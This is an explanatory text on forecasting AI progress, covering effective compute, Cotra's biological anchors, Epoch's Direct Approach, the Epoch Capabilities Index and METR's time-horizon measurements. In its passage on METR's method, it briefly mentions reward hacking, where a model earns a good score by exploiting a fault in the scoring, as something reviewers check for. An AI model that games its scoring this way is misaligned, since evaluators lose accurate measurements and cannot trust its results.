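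They found much larger gains when they varied the scale. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, a 2017 design that replaced the older LSTM. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending this trend to the size of a notable 2023 model gives a factor of 352. *Chinchilla scaling*, a better way to divide compute between model size and data, contributed another 3.7×, and the remaining improvements contributed 2.6×. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360×. Chinchilla scaling and the switch to transformers, whose gains both depend on size, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

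These results extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude, from LSTM experiments that used less than 10¹⁷ operations to a 2023 figure for 1.3 × 10²². Gundlach and colleagues say that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. But if the results are broadly right, someone training models with 10¹⁶ operations saw an efficiency gain of only about 20× over the whole period. In that case, a shortage of chips or power would slow algorithmic progress as well as growth in compute, and a forecast that assumes only compute growth slows would give too early a date.

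The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same efficient variant of the design. The series improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but has a constant 2× advantage over ordinary transformers.

Better data is the other likely source of the gains. Millidge (2025) argued for this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, and Patel and Han (2026) tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They paired published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and trained small models on each pair. Newer data cut the compute needed by 12×, and newer recipes cut it by 3.7×. Going from the oldest pair to the newest cut it by about 15× in total, or 1.57× a year. The total is again much less than the product of the separate gains.

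Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations and scored the models on fairly easy questions. They suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from text of mixed quality. They also think that better recipes helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that tests on small models can't detect.

Some apparent progress in algorithmic efficiency comes from how researchers count compute. In *distillation*, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the large model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so the reduction looks like a better algorithm even though the large model had to be trained first.

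### Effective compute

*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. It equals the compute a developer would have needed to get the same performance with the base year's methods.

Grok 4 (2025) was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 1,600 times as many as GPT-3. If algorithmic efficiency has improved 3× a year since 2020, it rose by a factor of 3⁵ = 243 over the five years, and Grok 4's effective compute is about 1.2 × 10²⁹, roughly 390,000 times GPT-3's. Ho's rate of 10× a year gives 5 × 10³¹, and Patel and Han's 1.57× gives about 5 × 10²⁷. The highest of these estimates is 10,000 times the lowest, though all three start from the same physical compute.

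Forecasters, including the AI Futures Project in its model, still use effective compute because ignoring efficiency would miss much of the growth. At 5× a year for compute and 3× for efficiency, effective compute grows 15× a year and doubles about every three months. This calculation assumes the efficiency gain is the same at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues' results contradict.

### Cotra's biological anchors

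Ajeya Cotra used biology to estimate the threshold. Her draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) forecasts when a developer could afford to train a model whose copies would amount to transformative AI (TAI). Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains the calculation.

Cotra first estimated how much compute a developer would need to build such a model with 2020 methods. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so she asked how much computation it had taken to produce a human brain. She counted this in several ways and gave each a weight.

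| Anchor | Assumption about the compute needed | Typical estimate (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network as fast as the brain, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
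| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with tasks of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same brain-sized network, with tasks of weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | As much as all nervous systems performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all of these are much too low. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm. For the lifetime anchor, she started with a raw figure of about 10²⁷ and raised it because human-made things are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts.

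Cotra gives most of the weight to the three neural network anchors. They multiply the brain's computation per second by the number of seconds of experience the network needs. That number depends on the *horizon*, roughly how long it takes to find out whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This is immediate for a model that predicts the next word but might take months for one that plans research projects. The horizon could be anything from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years), and Cotra called it the largest source of uncertainty.

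Each anchor is a range rather than a single number, and the weighted ranges add up to one probability distribution over the compute required. Cotra then projected what a developer could afford, using three trends:

- Better methods halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling a million-fold.
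- Spending on the largest training run grows quickly until 2025, then doubles every two years up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country.

The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the distribution below what a developer could afford that year. This came to about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

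### What Cotra got wrong

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post by *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander, traces most of the error in Cotra's original forecast to her estimate of algorithmic efficiency. She expected efficiency to grow 1.3× a year, while the actual rate is estimated at 3×. Her forecasts for spending and chip prices were close. Overall, she expected effective compute to grow about 3.6× a year, and by Epoch's figures it grew 10.7×.

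Cotra had based that rate mainly on the image-recognition study, which found a halving time of 16 months. She then slowed it down, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a single test but not at an ability as broad as transforming the economy. She also said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. John Crox later put Epoch's newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, which moved its date for AGI from 2043 to 2030. This correction depends on the 3× estimate, which itself has a very wide uncertainty interval.

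### Epoch's Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, estimates the computing power required from how well models predict text, rather than from comparisons with the brain. In its thought experiment, an ideal judge reads a passage and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. The better the model predicts human writing, the more the judge has to read. If a model could write something as long as a scientific paper without the judge detecting it, it could presumably also do the thinking that goes into one.

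Suppose the model's loss is *d* above the lowest possible loss, measured in natural-logarithm units per token. Each token then gives the judge about *d* units of evidence, so the judge needs about ln *k* / *d* tokens to reach odds of *k* to 1. With *d* = 0.01 and odds of 100 to 1, this is 460 tokens, or less than a page. For the judge to need 10,000 tokens to reach the same odds, *d* has to be about 22 times smaller.

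A scaling law converts this into compute. In the study that introduced Chinchilla scaling, *d* is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.154, so a 22-fold reduction takes about 500 million times more compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 with different data. With an exponent of 0.1, slightly higher than theirs, the same reduction would take more than 20 trillion times more compute.

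Epoch adjusts for real judges being less perceptive than an ideal one. It treats the result as an upper bound because a model can be very useful while still sounding like a machine. The rest of the method resembles Cotra's, but its central date is earlier, about 2033. The method has an advantage over the biological anchors, because researchers can measure how well a model predicts text but cannot check an estimate of the computation done by evolution. But a finished paper leaves out most of the failed attempts behind it, so a model could learn to write convincing papers without learning to do the research.

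### Objections and replies

The most common criticism of the biological anchors is that the required compute is a guess, with estimates running from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI, distrusted the whole method and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such approach has appeared and that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the anchor based on a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

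Even large errors in the estimated compute requirement also shift the forecast date relatively little. If effective compute grows 10.7× a year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 100,000 moves the date by about five years, though that still matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to plan for 2028 or 2033.

A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's post announcing the report, argued that the framework assumes very little, since someone who thinks data will be the bottleneck can enter a higher requirement. But the date then depends heavily on what the user enters. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* accepts that such an exercise has some value when done privately, but calls it a mistake to publish an estimate with so many caveats. In this case, though, publication helped, because it let the blogger Nostalgebraist examine the assumptions and single out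 the thin evidence behind the efficiency forecast.

A more basic objection, as Costa notes, is that compute is an input and not an ability. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU. Effective compute accounts for such differences, but researchers have to infer the efficiency gain from test scores. If a developer tunes a model to do well on a particular test, the improvement counts as an efficiency gain whether or not the model improves at other work.

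Counts of training compute can also miss improvements in how people use a model. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Ho cites an estimate that on some benchmarks this improved performance as much as using about ten times more pre-training compute, though it made the models more expensive to run. He observed in 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

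The main argument for using compute anyway is that it is unusually predictable. For models built to the same recipe, performance improves fairly steadily with compute. Companies also announce large data centres years before they open, so forecasters can anticipate part of the growth in compute. But a new data centre may not lead to a larger training run, because its owner can also use the chips for experiments or to serve customers.

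## Combining many benchmarks into one scale

Forecasters usually use benchmarks to measure what models can do with their training compute. But models improve so quickly that no single benchmark shows a trend for long.

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems, is a recent example. When Epoch released it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports a score below 10% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from that November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached about 75% the following spring, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 88% in June 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch revised the problems during this period, so the first and last scores are not from exactly the same test, but the revision cannot explain such a large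 change.

The models may have improved at a steady pace throughout, even though a graph of these scores would show almost no progress in 2025, a sharp rise in the first half of 2026, and then no progress at all. Epoch AI explains that a benchmark only separates models in the middle of its range, since bad and terrible models both score 0%, and good and superb ones both score 100%.

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and harder tests do not reliably last longer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench. METR's time-horizon tasks are nearly saturated too, and its researchers report that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

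### From test scores to a scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, offers a way to keep measuring progress after benchmarks saturate. It links easy, old benchmarks to hard, new ones through models tested on both. Google DeepMind funded the work. Epoch AI applies the same idea in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined 41 benchmarks as of June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

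The statistics come from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. As its capability increases further, the score climbs quickly at first and then flattens out near 100%.

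Running the formula backwards turns a score *p* into a distance between model and benchmark: *C* − *D* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *α*. With a slope of 1, a score of 50% means a distance of 0, 73% means 1 unit above the benchmark, 88% means 2 above and 12% means 2 below. Suppose three models have taken two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not tested |
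| B | 88% | 12% |
| C | Not tested | 73% |

If the easy benchmark's difficulty is set at 0, model A is at 0 and model B is at 2. B is also 2 units below the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 4. Model C is 1 unit above it, at 5. A and C have no test in common, but the calculation puts them 5 units apart. This gap could not be found from either benchmark alone, because A would be expected to score 2% on the hard one and C 99% on the easy one.

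The result depends heavily on the slopes and on model B, the only one scored on both benchmarks. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, the same scores would put its difficulty at 3 and model C at 3.5. Two scores per benchmark are too few to estimate the slopes, so in practice the method needs many models scored on overlapping sets of benchmarks.

The scale's zero point and unit also have to be set by convention. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because only the difference between the two matters. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves them unchanged. The Celsius scale has the same two free choices, which are fixed by the freezing and boiling points of water. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the ECI, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet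 at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a score of 160 doesn't mean a model is twice as capable as one that scores 80.

The slope determines how long a benchmark stays useful. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model must gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. If the best models gain 14 points a year, they take two and a half years to cover that range on WeirdML and less than one year on ARC-AGI.

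### How fast the scale has risen

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced about 6,800 scores, so four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. They left out models with three scores or fewer. The fit did not use release dates or training compute, so it had no built-in tendency to rate newer or larger models higher.

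The best models nevertheless improved along a fairly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). This is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or roughly 13 points on the ECI. Extending the line gives a capability of about 4.4 units by October 2028 (somewhere around 190 on the ECI), compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. Ho and colleagues call this forecast naive because it does not account for what drives the trend. A shortage of chips could slow progress, and AI that helps with AI research could speed it up.

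They also tested how soon the method would detect such a speed-up. They simulated models whose rate of improvement suddenly doubled, generated benchmark scores for them, and fitted a line with one bend to the resulting capabilities. With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected the change within two to three months. Larger accelerations were hardly any easier to detect. Noise mattered far more. Raising it from half to four times the moderate level made detection take about four times as long.

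But the method also raised false alarms 38% of the time, on average, in simulations with no acceleration. If there were a 10% chance that progress had doubled in speed, and the method always detected a doubling, an alarm would raise that chance to only 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.38), or about 23%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

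Applied to real scores, the method showed progress speeding up in April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69, or from about 8 ECI points a year to about 16. The new rate was 1.95 times the old one, just under the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set for an alarm. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, a dashboard from December 2025, gave a similar rate of 15.5 points a year since the start of 2024, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18.

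Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the question more thoroughly. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of trend to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line, another had separate lines for reasoning models and for all other models, and a third allowed one bend at any date. The other five were curves that steepen over time, some gently and some very fast. The steepest, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite date.

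A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch compared the trends by how well they predicted later scores. It fitted each trend to the data up to a certain date, measured the error over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also checked that a faster pace of releases was not making progress look faster.

The separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so we can't tell from the data whether progress shifted once to a higher speed or is still accelerating. The difference has little effect on forecasts for the next six months but a large effect on forecasts for 2030.

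WeirdML was the exception, with no sign of acceleration. Models taking it get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

The three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in both fields, so they are well suited to *reinforcement learning*, where a model practises on tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check, such as writing a good legal argument. The result is therefore more useful for forecasting when AI will automate programming than for forecasts about the whole economy.

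The cause of the speed-up is less clear. The bend in April 2024 came five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Some of the contrast between progress before and after the bend also comes from a single slow year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model since has led for much more than three months. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 with a score of 126.5, compared with 126.2 for GPT-4. The best non-reasoning models then gained 11 points in the following year. These early scores are uncertain by several points each, but they suggest that progress picked up before reasoning models arrived and that reasoning explains only part of the change.

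The line for the best models can also hide differences between companies. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. OpenAI had the best models after the first change, and Anthropic caught up after the second. If the whole industry had sped up twice, progress would now be four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's later jump came from the same advance in reasoning training, a year late. Others attribute it to AI tools speeding up Anthropic's research, which would make further acceleration more likely.

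### The trend in late 2026

Epoch AI last fitted the trend to data from September 1, 2026. The best reasoning models had gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 a year for the best non-reasoning models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Epoch counts only models that set a new record on release, which left 13 models for the first figure and 10 for the second.

Extending the line to December 3, 2026 gives 168.8, with a 90% interval of 165 to 175 for a new record-holder. Over the summer, the best models fell behind the line. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June and still held the record on September 1, when the trend had reached about 165. Later that month, GPT-6 Astra scored 166, almost exactly on the line. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 sharing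 first place. So the trend passed a short test on models not used to fit it, though a few months are too short to distinguish a straight line from a gentle curve.

The summer lag also shows that a single release is weak evidence about progress. The 90% interval for Fable 5 ran from 159 to 166, a range equal to almost half a year of progress at the current rate. Epoch has since adopted a Bayesian version of the model, which estimates a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope at once. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), this gives better-justified estimates of the uncertainty.

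Old scores can change because Epoch fits all the data together, so new results shift the estimates even for models that nobody has retested. Fable 5.1's score was 164 when GPT-6 Astra came out and 166 a few weeks later. Anyone checking an old ECI forecast should therefore take the starting point and the outcome from the same version of the index.

### Capability has no natural unit

The doubling of pace that Epoch AI reports is meaningful only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear in its FAQ, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

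Critics object that this equality comes from the formula, not from any fact about the models. The choice of S-shaped curve determines how many units separate two scores. On the standard curve with a slope of 1, the steps from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% are each one unit. On the complementary log-log curve, a common alternative in statistics that approaches 100% more abruptly, the third step is 56% as large as the first. Benchmark scores can help show which curve fits them better, but they can't by themselves show which spacing reflects real ability.

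Measurements of length avoid this problem because two one-metre rods laid end to end make two metres, but there is no similar way to check whether two improvements in AI are equal. The ranking of the models is much more reliable, since any curve that rises with capability puts a model that scores higher on every benchmark above one that scores lower.

The choice of scale affects forecasts. When Epoch launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, steady growth of 14 points a year on the ECI multiplies the time horizon by about seven each year. Both can correctly describe the same models, but a forecaster has to assume that progress will continue in a straight line on some scale. Two people who agree about every model so far can therefore make different predictions for 2030 if they choose different scales.

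The objection is less serious for the finding that progress sped up. Each model scores high on some benchmarks and low on others, so distortions from the shape of the curve should partly cancel out. Only a severe distortion concentrated around 2024 would make a steady trend look as though it had doubled in speed.

### Tests that follow the models

Such a distortion is possible because people design benchmarks in response to the models. A test attracts little interest if every model scores 0% or every model has mastered it, so designers aim for what the best models can nearly do. In 2024 and 2025 this often meant mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning, which developers were also training for. If the new tests favour the strengths of the new models, the scale will give those strengths more weight and progress will appear to speed up.

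The benchmarks' dates fit this explanation well. More than half of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list date from 2024 or 2025, and most of the others from 2022 or earlier. Only one, GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, dates from 2023. The old and new tests are therefore joined near the point where the trend bends. The steady progress on WeirdML also fits, since a single benchmark has no such join.

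The formula provides some protection. If a new test separates models more sharply than an old one, the fit gives it a steeper slope, so the larger differences in scores don't count as larger differences in capability. But this only works if all benchmarks follow the same basic curve and measure the same underlying ability. A better check would be to run old and new models on one broad set of tests, chosen in advance, and see whether the bend remains.

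Developers also train towards particular benchmarks, which Epoch acknowledges can inflate a model's score. They may publish only their best results, too. Epoch reduces this selective reporting by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results. But training towards a benchmark can inflate a score no matter who runs the test.

Combining benchmarks does not correct the faults in them. Of the four benchmark reviews that Epoch completed in October 2026, one found the benchmark sound and three found it flawed. In four further cases, the reviewers lacked the information to reach a verdict. If a tenth of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a perfect model will score about 90%, and the formula will treat the missing 10% as a lack of capability. Ho and colleagues think the method also overestimates the difficulty of new, very hard benchmarks, because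 most models score near zero on them, where the curve is flat.

The weighting of the benchmarks is also partly arbitrary. The method uses one average score for each benchmark, whether it contains thousands of questions or a few dozen. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would therefore double its influence, even though the models' answers would be the same.

### One number for uneven abilities

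A single number also assumes that a better model is better at everything. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, calculated separate indexes for two fields:

| Model | Overall ECI | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics. Which model is better depends on the task, so the overall ranking would mislead a forecaster who wants to know when AI will automate software engineering. A different mix of tests can even reverse that ranking. Vellum, a company that sells tools for building AI applications, cites the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which scored Fable 5.1 at 65.7 and GPT-6 Astra at 61.2.

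Ho and colleagues found similar differences in older models. Several Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a benchmark that asks where a photograph was taken. Gemini models did better than predicted on the photographs. Greg Burnham of Epoch found that two numbers explained most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first was close to general capability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", meaning strength in programming and weakness in vision and mathematics.

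Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained about 81% of the variation on average. The index therefore summarizes general progress reasonably well in one number, but it is a poor guide to any particular job.

### Why forecasters use the index anyway

The main alternative to the ECI for long-term trends is METR's time horizon, which has a natural unit but requires timing people on the test tasks. The ECI reuses published scores and takes seconds to calculate. It also covers far more kinds of task, including common-sense questions, video, games and software. When models score near the maximum on the existing tests, Epoch can add harder ones, provided that some models have informative scores on both the old and new tests.

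Ho and colleagues tested how well the combined scale predicts METR's time horizons. They used about 60% of the models METR had tested to work out a conversion from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, then tried it on the rest. The combined scale explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath alone explained 97%, but on only about ten models. Combining benchmarks thus seems to remove some of the noise in individual tests.

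Forecasters can also use the index to make predictions that can be checked. Suppose a new benchmark has a difficulty of 185. If the best models are at 168.8 in December 2026 and gain 14 points a year, they should reach 50% on it in about 14 months, in early 2028. Epoch AI publishes the curves needed to convert index values into benchmark scores. Such a forecast avoids the problem of units because the outcome is a score on a real test.

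The ECI is much less useful for predicting when AI will replace researchers. No human has a score on it, and nobody has established which value would correspond to AGI or an Automated Coder. Of the four parts of a forecast, it supplies an indicator and a trend but no threshold. Converting it into a time horizon does not solve this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculated that, at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch tested six models on tasks from its daily business. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

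## Measuring ability by the length of tasks

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. This is easier to interpret than a score of 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which means little to anyone who doesn't already know the index. METR's original tasks take people from one second to 30 hours, so GPT-2 and the models of late 2025 fit on the same scale, which no ordinary benchmark allows.

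### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest 66 are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes. Writing a program that converts data between two formats takes 56 minutes when the rules have to be worked out from sample files. The last seven are machine learning research problems, which count as eight hours each.

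METR then hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they could. The professionals generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI. The first suite used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. A task's *human time* is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one engineer finishes in one hour and another in four, the human time is two hours. For 21 tasks without timings, the researchers estimated the human time themselves.

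Next, each model attempts the same tasks through a *scaffold*, software that lets it run commands and see the results. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times per task, and METR later settled on six runs. A program scores every attempt. If the score is a number rather than a pass or fail, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. For the research problems, the pass mark is the average score that people reached in about eight hours. Reviewers also look for *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a fault in the scoring instead of doing the task. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks per model.

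The final step is to fit a curve to the results:

*p* = σ(*β* × (ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes people, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* determines how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Epoch AI uses the same S-shaped curve, σ, in its index, but it infers a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores, whereas METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people take to complete it. METR also gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

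Suppose a model makes 40 attempts at tasks of each of five lengths. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Human time | Successes out of 40 | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 38 | 95% | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 31 | 78% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 21 | 53% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 8 | 20% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 2 | 5% | 6% |

The best fit has a horizon very close to 60 minutes and a *β* very close to 1. When *β* is exactly 1, the formula simplifies to *p* = *h* / (*h* + *t*), so the odds of success are *h* to *t*. For a four-hour task the odds are 1 to 4, a 20% chance. For a 15-minute task they are 4 to 1, an 80% chance. This model therefore has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

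The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 4^(1/*β*). With a *β* of 0.8, which gives a flatter curve, the factor is 5.7. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The two grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 and 207 days.

An employer would probably care more about a 99% horizon, but measuring one would require many very short tasks, and the result would be very sensitive to mistakes in the tasks.

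### Length measures difficulty, not running time

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it doesn't mean the AI can work on its own for two hours, as people often assume. The model is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, partly because it can often write a program in one go.

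A model can run all night without showing an eight-hour horizon, because it may have spent the night on something a person could finish in 20 minutes, or on many small jobs. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. A long task, in METR's sense, is one that can't easily be split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

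The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, and doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on each one. In the first suite, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. When a model tried a task several times, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the attempts were independent, this would have happened only about 60% of the time. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than you would expect from a 50% success rate.

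A model's measured horizon also depends on whose time METR measures. The contractors come to each task without background knowledge, like a new employee or a freelancer. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers on a small set of real fixes to METR's own software. The models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times did. If the same ratio held for the whole suite, a horizon of 320 minutes would correspond to 18 to 64 minutes of work by someone who already knew the code.

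### Seven months, then about four

With the first suite, the horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for its o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, which gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic growth, but exponential growth fitted much better than either.

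To find out what had improved, researchers read through a sample of failed attempts. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, a 2024 reasoning model. The comparison understates the improvement, because o1 was failing at harder tasks. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failures.

o3 was already above the long-run line, which suggested that growth had sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, strengthened this impression. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR tested 14 models on the new suite, none of them from before 2023.

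| Tasks | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suite, original fit | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240) | 3.4× |
| First suite, later fit | Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 4.6× |
| First suite, later fit | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10× |
| Version 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9× |
| Version 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |
| November 2026 update | Recent models | About 3.6 months | 10× |

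The growth rates in the last column differ by a factor of five, although the doubling times look fairly close. Much of the difference depends on the starting date. If METR adds the old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new ones, the doubling time since 2019 is 196 days, the same as with the old suite. Forecasters who quote "the METR trend" therefore have to say which period they mean. The fit since 2024 best reflects current conditions, but it uses the fewest models.

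By early 2026, few tasks in the suite were still difficult for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written after Cotra joined METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the figure literally. The suite had few very long tasks, and when a model succeeds at nearly all of them, there are too few failures to estimate precisely where its success rate drops to 50%. The true horizon could be much longer than the longest task.

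Small details of the fitting also matter more at this end of the scale. In February, METR had put Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at only about an hour, a 14-fold gap, compared with a four- to sixfold gap in earlier models. In March, METR corrected a mistake in *regularisation*, a setting that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme.

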